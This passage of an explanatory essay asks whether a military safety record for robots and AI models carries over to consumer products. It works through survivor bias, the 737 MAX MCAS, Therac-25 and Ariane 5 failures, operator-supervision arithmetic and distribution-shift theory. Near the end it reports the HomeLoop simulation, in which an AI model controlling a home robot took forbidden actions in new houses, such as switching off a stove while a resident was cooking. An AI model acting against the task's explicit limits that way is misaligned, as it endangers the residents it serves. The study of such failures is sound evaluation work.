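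Independent counts of losses also have gaps. The websites Oryx and Válka.online count destroyed vehicles from published photographs and videos, and by April 2026 they had found 207 lost Ukrainian ground robots. The single brigade that was losing two to five a day would lose that many in six weeks to three and a half months. Either that brigade was very unusual, or most losses never appear in public.

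Survivor bias adds to the problem, because a robot that lasts longer is more likely to be reported on. Suppose every robot faced the odds reported near Pokrovsk, and that the average of two sorties there means two completed trips before the robot is lost. If the risk is the same on every trip, the chance of surviving each one is 2/3, and the chance of surviving 18 in a row is (2/3)^18, or about 1 in 1,500. According to the Modern War Institute, Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025. At those odds, about ten of them would complete 18 sorties by luck alone, and a seller could truthfully advertise any of the ten as battle-tested. The Termit with 18 sorties may have had a safer route, but we can't tell from its record alone whether it was well made or lucky.

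Claims also grow stronger as people repeat them. In 2024 the Ukrainian General Staff used a model to estimate that ground robots could reduce personnel losses by up to 30% in the units they support, according to Bidochko. The Modern War Institute's article presents this forecast as a result, saying the General Staff reports that robots have reduced casualties by up to 30%. Likewise, the Lowy Institute mentions an armed robot that reportedly held a position for about 45 days. The Insider describes what appears to be the same case, but adds that operators brought the robot back every evening. If so, the robot worked day shifts and could be repaired each night, which is much weaker evidence of endurance than 45 days of continuous work would be.

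Secrecy can prevent outsiders from finding such mistakes. An army has good reasons not to publish how its equipment fails, since its enemies could use the information, and a company may keep its test results confidential. The AI Now Institute complains that the public cannot see evaluations of Lavender and Gospel, two AI systems that Israel has used to select targets in Gaza. Secrecy doesn't mean that a system is bad, but customers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the seller's claims.

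### Commercial AI and the rules for testing it

Some critics think that military adoption of AI has made safety standards worse. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, focus on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Engineers already have risk thresholds for other technologies, which are levels of risk above which somebody must act. Under one common scheme, a safety function at the lowest level may fail in up to 10% of the cases in which it is needed, and one at the highest level in no more than 0.01%. Khlaaf and West argue that American society set its thresholds for nuclear power through democratic deliberation, even during the Cold War, but has not done so for AI. AI companies instead use general tests of what their models can do, and cite a supposed arms race with China to justify quick adoption.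 As a result, Khlaaf and West believe, military systems go into service with risks that ordinary safety engineering would reject.

Their examples include the Israeli army's use of foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages when choosing targets, although such models were known to be inaccurate in Arabic. Another is an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children who had none. They also criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence but tested general capabilities instead of following established safety practice. The task force ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

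These cases are good evidence that armies have used AI systems without enough testing. They are weaker evidence that thresholds have fallen, because Khlaaf and West don't compare the risk an army accepted for similar systems before and after it adopted commercial AI. Khlaaf and West want armies to keep to their established standards, and don't think military safety engineering is poor in general. Contrary to the seller's argument, they worry that if armies get used to weak evidence for AI, police forces and power companies may come to accept it too.

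The formal rules have meanwhile become more detailed, at least in the United States. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets policy for operational and live-fire testing. Operational testing examines whether a system works for its intended users under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing examines what weapons do to it, or what it does to its targets. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for both kinds of testing on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The two documents took effect on the same day in December 2024. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests, during development, and deals with the problems that arise when a system has few or no human operators. The cyber testing manual followed in March 2026.

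So the US military does have standards for AI, but they don't settle what testers should measure. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that testers and operators keep revising their measures together, because a system's technical scores may not match its performance in operation. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues from experience with self-driving cars that only real-world testing uncovers some hidden kinds of failure, and that relying on simulation alone could be catastrophic. Simulation can still be valuable. DOT&E credits a simulator with making adequate testing of the F-35 possible, because it could create realistic scenarios with many threats at once.

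More importantly for a consumer, a rule that requires testing doesn't show how a particular product performed. The 2024 manual isn't evidence that a robot soldiers took to Iraq 20 years earlier was reliable, or that one a Ukrainian workshop rebuilt last week is. A company that cites military testing should be able to name the test, the product version and the result.

### Checking the invented robot's log

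The invented company has a log of 10,000 missions without a harmful failure. Suppose the army sent the robot out 10,500 times, but its clerks logged only the missions from which a robot came back. Something went wrong in each of the 500 missing missions. Most of those robots may have hit mines, but if five of them lost their connection and ran into somebody, the true rate of harmful failures was about 1 in 2,100 missions.

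To rule out selective record-keeping, the company would need a list of all missions started as well as those completed. For every robot that didn't return, it would need a report showing whether the cause was a machine fault, a crew mistake or an enemy attack. It can fairly exclude losses to enemy fire, which a home robot won't face, but only where someone has established the cause. It also needs the army's written definition of harm, because a unit under fire may not have reported a bruised foot or a crushed fence. If the army releases only the total of 10,000, nobody outside can tell whether the robot was safe or the records were selective.

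## Checking that the product and its supervision are the same

Suppose the army releases its full mission list and the log turns out to be accurate. The company's record still covers only one version of the navigation software, running with particular sensors on a robot that army mechanics maintained, while a trained soldier watched and could press a stop button. If any of these changes, the rate of harm may change. An assessor therefore has to compare each part of that arrangement with what the company now sells.

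| Part of the arrangement | What an assessor asks |
|---|---|
| Software | Which version earned the record, and what has the maker changed since? |
| Sensors | Are the number, type and position the same? What happens when one gives a false reading? |
| Operators | Who watched the system, and with what training? How often did they step in? |
| Maintenance | Who repaired it, and how did they check the repair? |
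| Back-up protections | What would have prevented harm if the software had failed? Does the new product still have it? |

The maker may not know all the answers. Two well-documented cases, one from aviation and one from medicine, show how easily people can miss an important difference.

### MCAS on the tanker and the 737 MAX

Boeing first used MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), the flight-control software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, on the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker developed from the 767 airliner. According to Quartz's *Boeing’s 737 Max MCAS has better designed military forerunner*, the software was meant to counter the nose's tendency to pitch up on both planes. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack (the angle between the main wing and the oncoming air) became too large.

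*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, compares the two versions.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
| Pushes on the nose | One per activation | Repeated, for as long as the reading stayed high |
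| Strength | Limited, so pilots could counteract it | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement per push |
| Pilot override | Pull back on the stick | Carry out an emergency procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

On the 737 MAX, pilots could also interrupt a push with switches on the control wheel, but the software would push again five seconds later. The committee's comparison relies partly on an Air Force factsheet and on a *Wall Street Journal* article that Quartz also used, so the committee's and Quartz's accounts are not independent. But The Seattle Times' *The inside story of MCAS*, which had its own sources, also describes the tanker's design as "very different".

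The 737 MAX version of MCAS also changed during development. At first it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airline pilots don't normally meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let the software act at those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A few hours after managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, writing that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

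Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which gave it a commercial reason to make the software sound familiar. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function, because calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replies that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. That may be true, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that the information had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The committee also quotes the panel's view that the differences from the tanker's version were reason enough to treat MCAS as new. Most pilots didn't learn that MCAS existed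 until after the first crash.

Sumwalt (2019), head of the US accident investigation agency, described both 737 MAX crashes to the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*. In October 2018, one sensor on a Lion Air plane read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few pushes, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines plane jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. MCAS activated again, and another 157 people died.

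Maintenance also contributed, because a workshop had calibrated the Lion Air sensor wrongly during an earlier repair and nobody noticed when it was installed in the aircraft (FAA, 2020). Pilots should also have had a warning that the two sensors disagreed, but the committee found that it didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet, because the software activated it only on planes whose airline had bought an optional display. So even two new 737 MAX aircraft could differ in a way that mattered for safety.

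On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They noticed the stabilizer moving by itself, switched off its electric motor and landed safely. In a log of only harmful failures, that flight would count as a success, although the crew may have prevented a crash.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. In ten seconds it would reach the full 2.5 degrees. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA. Even a fast response in that test would have been weak evidence because, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review points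 out, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight isn't expecting one.

MCAS moved the stabilizer when and as far as its detailed rules specified. But Boeing also required, more broadly, that MCAS not interfere with recovery from a dive, and the committee concludes that it did not meet this requirement on either flight.

Boeing carried over the tanker system's name, its purpose and the idea of letting software move the stabilizer, but not the second sensor, the single push or the easy override. The committee compares how the two systems behaved, which does not settle whether they shared any code. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had reused data, architecture and assumptions from "a previous aircraft configuration" without checking closely enough that they suited the MAX. That may not mean the tanker,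 since the MAX also descends from older 737s. By the committee's account, Boeing based its case for light scrutiny on the resemblance to Speed Trim, so the regulator was not misled by a military record. But a seller could truthfully have said that MCAS had flown on an Air Force tanker, and a buyer who accepted that as evidence would have been relying on safeguards that the airliner lacked.

The FAA later required changes that made the MAX more like the tanker. MCAS now uses both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also stops while the pilots can still raise the nose.

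### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

A protection can also hide a fault for years, until somebody removes the protection. This happened with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the 1980s. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes how it grew out of the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, which added computers to older machines that hospitals had used without them. The computer only added convenience, and the makers kept the usual hardware interlocks, which are physical switches and circuits that stop the beam when a part is in the wrong position. On the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks.

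AECL's programmers reused older code in that software, starting from the Therac-6 package and adding routines from the Therac-20. The company's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the Therac-20 routines, so he would have given the wrong answer if an assessor had asked which code the company had reused.

The machine's job had changed too. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, while the Therac-25 could treat a patient with either X-rays or electrons. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment does, because a filter in the beam's path absorbs most of the energy. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam comes on when the filter is not in place, the patient gets an enormous overdose. The Therac-6 had only one mode, so experience with it could not have shown whether its software would keep two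 modes apart.

In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other settings. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the one she had requested. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The patient may have received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) instead of the 180 his doctor had prescribed. He died five months later. Before the accident, the centre had used the machine for two years, on more than 500 patients, without a serious accident. Six people received massive overdoses from AECL's 11 installed machines between 1985 and 1987.

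According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 contained the same software error that led to the deaths in Tyler, but it injured nobody because its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-20's good record therefore depended on those interlocks. AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 but left out much of that protection.

AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety in 1983. Leveson reports that the analysis excluded software errors, on the grounds that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion and did not justify the number.

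Human supervision was weaker than it looked. In Tyler, the operator sat outside a shielded room and could monitor the patient only by video and intercom. On the day of the accident, the video was unplugged and the intercom was broken. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that malfunction messages were common, and that her instructors had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. People who have seen dozens of false alarms and been told the machine is safe will probably miss a real failure.

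Checking the code is not enough, even though coding errors contributed to the accidents in this case. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) points out that these accidents were unusual in that respect. Most accidents with computers come from errors in the requirements, such as a condition that the designers overlooked. Two products can therefore run identical code with no coding errors, and one can still be dangerous because the requirements suited only the other.

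### Taking away the operator

Trained American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan generally steered their ground robots by remote control, so the robots' records largely reflect how well the soldiers drove. If soldiers had steered the hypothetical army robot this way, its 10,000 missions would provide almost no evidence about its navigation software. They would be better evidence if the software steered and a soldier stepped in only when something was going wrong.

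A home robot has no trained soldier supervising it. Its owner has probably never practised stopping it and may be at work or asleep. The only person in the room may be a small child, who is among those most in need of protection.

The effect on the rate of harm is easy to calculate. Let u be the rate of would-be harmful failures, those that would hurt somebody or damage something if nobody stepped in. Let c be the share of them that the operators catch. Then

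harmful failures per hour = u(1 − c).

Suppose, in this invented example, that the soldiers caught 95% of would-be harmful failures. Then c was 0.95 and the harmful rate in the field was 0.05u. With nobody watching, c is 0 and the rate is u, 20 times as high with the same software.

| Share the operators caught | Harmful rate without them, compared with the field |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
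| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The better the soldiers were at catching the robot's failures, the less its clean record shows about how it will behave alone. Any estimate of its failure rate without supervision also depends heavily on the share of failures the soldiers caught, which is hard to measure. Few people watching a mission could tell an operator who catches 95% of failures from one who catches 99%, but the difference changes the estimate by a factor of five.

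If the household also catches some failures, the multiplier is (1 − c at home)/(1 − c in the field), where c is the fraction of failures caught. Suppose someone is in the room half the time and, when present, stops 30% of would-be accidents. The household then catches 15%, so occasional attention from an untrained owner lowers the multiplier only from 20 to 17.

The company can't estimate c from a log of harmful failures. Suppose the robot would do harm once in 1,000 hours if nobody intervened. Its 10,000 hours would contain about ten such failures, and soldiers who caught 95% of them would miss only half a failure on average, so the log could easily be empty. The company also needs a record of every time a soldier took over or pressed the stop button. Not every intervention prevented an accident, since a nervous soldier may have stopped the robot well before it was in trouble. Engineers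 could replay the sensor data from each intervention in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it.

The factor of 20 ignores the harm that operators cause by mistake, which a robot without an operator avoids. The formula also uses one average for every kind of failure. A soldier may catch nearly every slow drift towards a ditch but hardly any sudden lurches. If lurches cause most of the harm at home, the soldier's absence matters less than the average suggests.

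The company could also replace the soldier with another protection. In the invented home robot, a drop sensor wired straight to the motors could cut the power at the top of a staircase. If it worked in 95% of the cases where the navigation software failed to stop, it would protect against falls as well as the soldier, but it wouldn't protect a child's fingers. An assessor would want to see the wiring, because if the sensor sends its signal through the navigation computer, one crash could disable both the navigation software and the sensor's protection. Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, a later look back at the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

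### Version changes in AI models

An AI model can change while its name and appearance stay the same. This often happens through fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts many of the numbers that together produce all the model's answers. In a vehicle's ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change to the battery display cannot affect the brakes. It is much harder to show that training a model to write army supply reports has left its medical advice unchanged, so the developer has to test the medical advice again.

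Frequent updates also divide a long record into short ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an army asked a chatbot 240,000 questions over two years, while the developer replaced the underlying model every two months. Only about 20,000 of the answers came from the latest of the 12 versions. If the version now on sale came out after the trial, none of the answers came from it. The older answers are still some evidence, much as a car maker's last model is evidence about its next one, but a seller cannot credit the whole total to the current version. Some safety standards set formal limits on how much a product may change before its past operation stops counting.

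Pan and colleagues warn that a new prompt or software tool can make earlier evidence inapplicable, even when the model is the same. A consumer app will almost certainly have different standing instructions from a military system and connect to different tools. In the military, people may also compare each of a transcription model's translations with the recording before anyone acts on it. If they catch 95% of its dangerous errors, a tourist who uses the same model to read a medicine label without that check faces 20 times the rate of uncaught errors, even if the label is no harder to translate.

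Government versions can also have different safeguards. An intelligence analyst may need to ask about explosives, so a developer might loosen the refusals it uses for the public. It might also run the model on a closed network without the public service's filters, and rely on staff vetting instead. A good record under those conditions would show that vetted analysts rarely caused harm with the model, but it would be little evidence of what would happen if a teenager had the same access. Restoring the refusals doesn't make the record transfer either, because refusals can also cause harm, such as when a model won't discuss medicine doses with a parent whose child has just swallowed some pills.

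An assessor should therefore ask which exact version of the model was used, what standing instructions, tools and filters it had, and who checked its output. As with MCAS, a shared name does not show that two systems are the same.

### Where consumer products have the advantage

The company can reply that oversight of its home robots will be better than the army's in some respects. Its 100,000 robots together run for 100,000 hours a day, ten times the hours in the entire military record. A fault that appears once in 100,000 hours would probably never have appeared in military use, but it would appear in a home about once a day. If the robots report back, engineers can see the same fault in several kitchens and send a correction to every robot overnight. An army robot may be out of radio contact, and its faults may be secret.

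This is a good reply for frequent, minor faults that the robot's sensors can detect. But a soldier with a stop button can prevent the first injury, while fleet data only helps to prevent later ones. The data also depends on what the robot detects, and a robot that can't distinguish a toddler from a cushion may report an injury as a bump. And every update creates a new version, which the company can install in 100,000 homes before anyone has used it for long.

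Aviation has fleet-wide oversight that few consumer products can match, and it still failed to prevent the second 737 MAX crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that the order did not mention the MCAS software, which Boeing told airlines about only three days later. Boeing began work on an update while the planes kept flying. Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor and, according to the flight data that Sumwalt presents, apparently used them. The plane was already badly out of balance, and with the motor off, pilots have to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel that becomes very hard to turn at high speed.

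A company that relies on updates and monitoring after release should be able to show how long it takes to find and fix a dangerous fault, and whether it can stop all its robots in the meantime.

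## Comparing the situations each system meets

Even with the same software and equally good supervision, a robot can do more harm per hour in a house than in the field because it spends more of its time near people. A robot that is nearly harmless on empty ground but clumsy around people will look safe to an army that seldom uses it near anyone, but a family would soon notice the problem.

### The operational profile

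An operational profile lists the situations a system meets and how often it meets each of them. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, used it to divide development effort among a program's functions according to how much people use them. An assessor needs the same list to carry a failure rate from one setting to another, because the overall rate is a weighted sum:

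failure rate = sum over all situations of (share of use × failure rate in that situation).

Suppose the invented robot meets only three kinds of situation, and its rate of harmful failures in each is the same in the army as at home. The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Harmful failures per hour | Share of army use | Army share × rate | Share of home use | Home share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
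| Open ground or floor | 0.00001 | 90% | 0.000009 | 20% | 0.000002 |
| Doorways | 0.00005 | 9% | 0.0000045 | 50% | 0.000025 |
| Near untrained people | 0.001 | 1% | 0.00001 | 30% | 0.0003 |
| All use | | 100% | 0.0000235 | 100% | 0.000327 |

The same robot does harm about once in 43,000 hours in the army and about once in 3,000 hours in the home, a rate about 14 times as high. These rates are compatible with the army's record of no harmful failures in 10,000 hours. At the army's rate of 0.0000235 per hour, we would expect 0.235 harmful failures in that time, so the chance of seeing none is about 79%.

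The factor of 14 excludes the effect of any change in supervision. If soldiers caught 95% of would-be failures in every situation, and the table's rates cover only the failures they missed, then removing the soldiers multiplies the home rate by another 20, to almost 280 times the army's.

The company partly controls the profile. If it let the home robot run only when everyone was out, the robot might spend 40% of its time on open floor, 59% in doorways and 1% near somebody who had come home early. The rate would then be 0.0000435, less than twice the army's. A family with small children who are home all day would have a much worse profile than the one in the table, so a single average for all customers can hide the households at most risk.

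In a real case nobody would know the three rates, and the army's log would be a poor guide to the most important one, the rate of harmful failures near untrained people. Only about 100 of the log's 10,000 hours were near such people. Even if that rate were one per 1,000 hours, there would be only about a 10% chance of a harmful failure in those 100 hours.

Even if the three separate rates are unknown, the shares limit how far the home rate can exceed the army's. Dividing each home share by the army share gives 0.22 for open ground, 5.6 for doorways and 30 for untrained people. The home rate can therefore be at most 30 times the army's, because no situation adds more than 30 times as much to the home rate as it adds to the army's. This holds only if the list of situations is complete and each situation's rate is the same in both settings.

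### A situation with no record

Now add a toddler on the stairs. Suppose this takes up 1% of the robot's time at home, out of the 30% it spends near untrained people, and none of its time in the army. If r is the unknown rate of harm in this situation, the home rate is

0.000317 + 0.01r.

If a toddler on the stairs is no riskier than any other untrained person, r is 0.001 and the total is still 0.000327. If the robot does harm once in every ten hours it spends near a toddler on the stairs, r is 0.1 and the total is about four times as high.

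We can't use the army's record to choose between these values, because r is multiplied by a share of zero in the army's sum. The army's overall rate is the same whether r is 0.001 or 0.1, and a million more missions of the same kind would not change that. The limit of 30 no longer holds either, because calculating it would mean dividing 1% by zero.

The combination of people and a sudden drop can be more dangerous than either alone, so it isn't enough for the company to reply that its robot has encountered each separately. For example, rolling backwards to make way for people is sensible on level ground but dangerous at the top of a staircase. Reweighting the log can't show that a new situation is enough like an old one, though engineers may be able to show this from the design or from tests.

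### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software in a guidance unit practically the same as Ariane 4's. According to Furniss's coverage of the inquiry for FlightGlobal, the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches.

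The guidance unit measured the rocket's position and movement, and the main computer used its data to steer. One part of the software aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight. This meant that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. The Board presumed that the project kept it anyway because nobody wanted to change software that had worked well.

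This part of the software calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables for which such a conversion might fail, but they protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that the other three would stay in range because of physical limits or a large safety margin. This number was one of the three, and they were right about it on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

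Almost 37 seconds into the sequence, the number grew too large and the backup unit shut down. The active unit ran identical software and shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The Ariane 4 record was genuine, and nobody had removed a protection from the guidance unit the way AECL had removed one from the Therac-25. But the record contained no flights with Ariane 5's horizontal velocity, so another 57 successful Ariane 4 launches would have provided no evidence of this fault.

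The engineers could have written down this new situation in advance, unlike an encounter with an unexpected toddler, because they had planned the trajectory. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against it. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The Board accepted that the reasons for this substitution were technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. Feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals on the ground would have exposed the fault. In *ESA's Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

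### Harsher conditions and wider ones

The guidance unit had also passed harsh tests. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, they rigorously covered all environmental factors and exceeded the conditions expected on Ariane 5. The results were good evidence that the unit could withstand its physical surroundings, but they gave no evidence about how its software would handle a new trajectory.

Conditions are harsher when they put more stress on a system, and wider when they include more kinds of situation. An army robot might spend 10,000 hours in heat and dust on the same few tracks. Conditions in a house are much gentler but wider, since a robot there may encounter a dog, a trailing cable, a mirror and a child trying to ride on it within a single hour.

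Danger can even narrow the range of situations a system meets. Bomb-disposal teams move bystanders away before they send in a robot, so a robot can have a long record of such missions with almost no contact with untrained people. The record is still useful for judging how well the robot's tracks grip rubble.

A seller might compare the share of difficult situations in the two settings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, make this comparison for a self-driving car in one city. They define a setting by which situations occur and how often, because a car that meets the same rain and darkness more often will fail more often. In their illustrative figures, 14% of autumn and winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in spring and summer. They use the lower share to support a belief that the car fails no more often in summer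 than in winter.

That is reasonable for two seasons in one city, since rain and darkness are difficult for the car in both. But it would mislead an assessor who based the list of adverse situations on army experience. With rubble, mud and radio jamming on the list, a house would seem to contain almost no adverse situations, and the assessor would not count the toddler on the stairs. The assessor has to list what is difficult for this robot in each setting before comparing the shares of adverse situations.

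### Distribution shift and reweighting

Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, a change between the data on which a model was trained or tested and the data it receives in use. The simplest kind is covariate shift, which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes as a change in the mix of inputs but not in the correct answer for any particular input. The paper also describes correlation shift, in which the model relies on a pattern that happened to hold in training but no longer does. Software trained on army footage might learn to recognise people partly by their helmets, and then overlook someone who isn't wearing one.

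Under covariate shift, an assessor can reweight old results to estimate performance in the new setting. If input x occurs with frequency p(x) in the source domain and q(x) in the target, each old result on x gets the weight q(x)/p(x). For the invented robot, these weights were 0.22, 5.6 and 30, so one harmful failure near an untrained person would count thirty times in the estimate for the home.

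Reweighting works only where the two domains overlap, meaning that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. The toddler on the stairs breaks this condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a model can behave perfectly on every kind of input in its training data while its behaviour on other inputs remains unconstrained. Even where the domains overlap, the estimate can be unreliable. If the old data includes only a few examples of an input that will be common in the new setting, the estimate depends heavily on whether one of those few went wrong.

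Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), proved a limit that doesn't require overlap. It concerns models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a person ahead:

target error ≤ source error + D + λ.

The source error is the share of wrong answers in the source domain. A good record can make this term small, but it does not affect the other two.

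D is the distance between the domains. Any two models of the type in use will disagree at some rate in the source domain and at some rate in the target domain. D is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of models. D depends only on the inputs, so a company could estimate it from household recordings without anyone marking the right answers.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single model of a given type can achieve across both domains. It is large if no model of that type can do well in both, for instance because similar inputs call for different answers. An army robot may be right to push through tall grass. At home, a curtain might look much the same to its sensors and have a child behind it. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the target domain, which a military record doesn't contain.

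The bound follows from three facts. In the target domain, our model's error rate is at most the best joint model's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of D, that disagreement rate is at most D higher than in the source domain. When the two models disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate in the source domain is at most the sum of their error rates there.

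The bound is usually too loose for a safety case. With invented figures of 0.1% for the source error, 20% for D and 1% for λ, the target error could be as high as 21.1%, although it could also be far lower. If toddlers on stairs make up 1% of the home's inputs and none of the army's, and two models could differ about them while agreeing on everything else, D is at least 1%. No amount of success in the field could then bring the bound below 1%. The formula also gives a needless stop the same weight as a collision with a child. It is more useful for showing which questions a good record leaves open than for producing a number to rely on.

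### What happens when a robot changes house

One recent experiment comes close to testing whether reweighting would work for a home robot. In *HomeLoop*, ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated homes in which an AI model controls a robot and connected devices such as smoke alarms and stoves. They ran most of their tests in one house, then tested one model, Gemma 4 31B, in ten other homes on 174 tasks of the same 20 types.

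Since the mix of tasks differed, the results from the original house were reweighted to match. If the task types had captured everything that mattered, the model should have succeeded 60.3% of the time, but it succeeded only 42.0% of the time. Success fell from 70.6% to 47.1% on household hazards and from 66.7% to 40.0% on residents' requests. All 174 tasks were possible in these homes, since a scripted program with full knowledge of the simulation had completed them.

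In 15 of these runs, the model also took actions that the task forbade, though it had taken none in the comparable tests in the original house. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where that task was tested. Because those earlier tests recorded no forbidden actions, any reweighting of their results would still have forecast none.

The experiment tested one model in simulation and ran each of the 20 task types once in each home. The result for the original house therefore rests on only 20 runs, and the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But the experiment shows that two settings can fit the same category and still differ in a way that affects the robot's performance. The category "near untrained people" in the invented example has the same weakness, because it could cover both adults who keep their distance from an army robot and a toddler who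 hugs a home robot.

Other recent tests of robot software also show losses. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tabletop tasks, all four models did worse when conditions differed from those in training, and one fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. The drop was larger in *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, where the model that did best on unfamiliar tasks succeeded at 25.2% of them, compared with 80.2% of tasks it had seen in training. In medical imaging, *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that a model became worse at telling tumours from normal tissue on images from two other sites.

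All these results concern learned models and measure task success rather than harm to people. They don't show that an army robot will be dangerous at home, but a seller who expects performance to stay the same in a new setting should have to provide evidence.

### Making the comparison

The company should list the situations its robot will meet in houses before it looks at the army's log. If it starts from the log, it will tend to list what the log contains. It can ask a varied group of households to record what happens around an ordinary robot vacuum, and study reports of household accidents for rare events. A self-driving car company needs to make a similar list whenever it expands to another city.

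The list has to separate situations in which the robot might behave differently or do different harm. A single entry for "obstacle in the way" would be too broad, because it would cover both a trash bin and a baby. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, placed different obstacles, including these two, at the same spot on the same route in simulated kitchens. None of the models they tested consistently moved more cautiously past people and pets than past sturdy objects. In one group of models, between 42% and 59% of the runs that reached the goal involved a collision.

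If the categories are very fine, each will contain only a few hours of data. A sensible compromise is to split a category only when there is a reason to expect different failure rates. Measurable conditions, such as speed, slope or step height, need a range as well as a name. After the Ariane 5 accident, the programme set out to register all the limits of the rocket's onboard software, according to de Dalmau and Gigou in *Ariane-5*. The company could do the same for its navigation software and then check each limit against the conditions in a house.

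Next, the company estimates how often each situation occurs at home and looks up how many hours of it the army's log contains. For the invented robot, the result might look like this:

| Situation at home | Share of home use | Hours in the army's log | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 20% | 9,000 | Plenty, if floors resemble open ground in the ways that matter |
| Doorways | 50% | 900 | Some, for half of all home use |
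| Near untrained people, away from the stairs | 29% | 100 | Very little |
| Toddler on the stairs | 1% | 0 | None |

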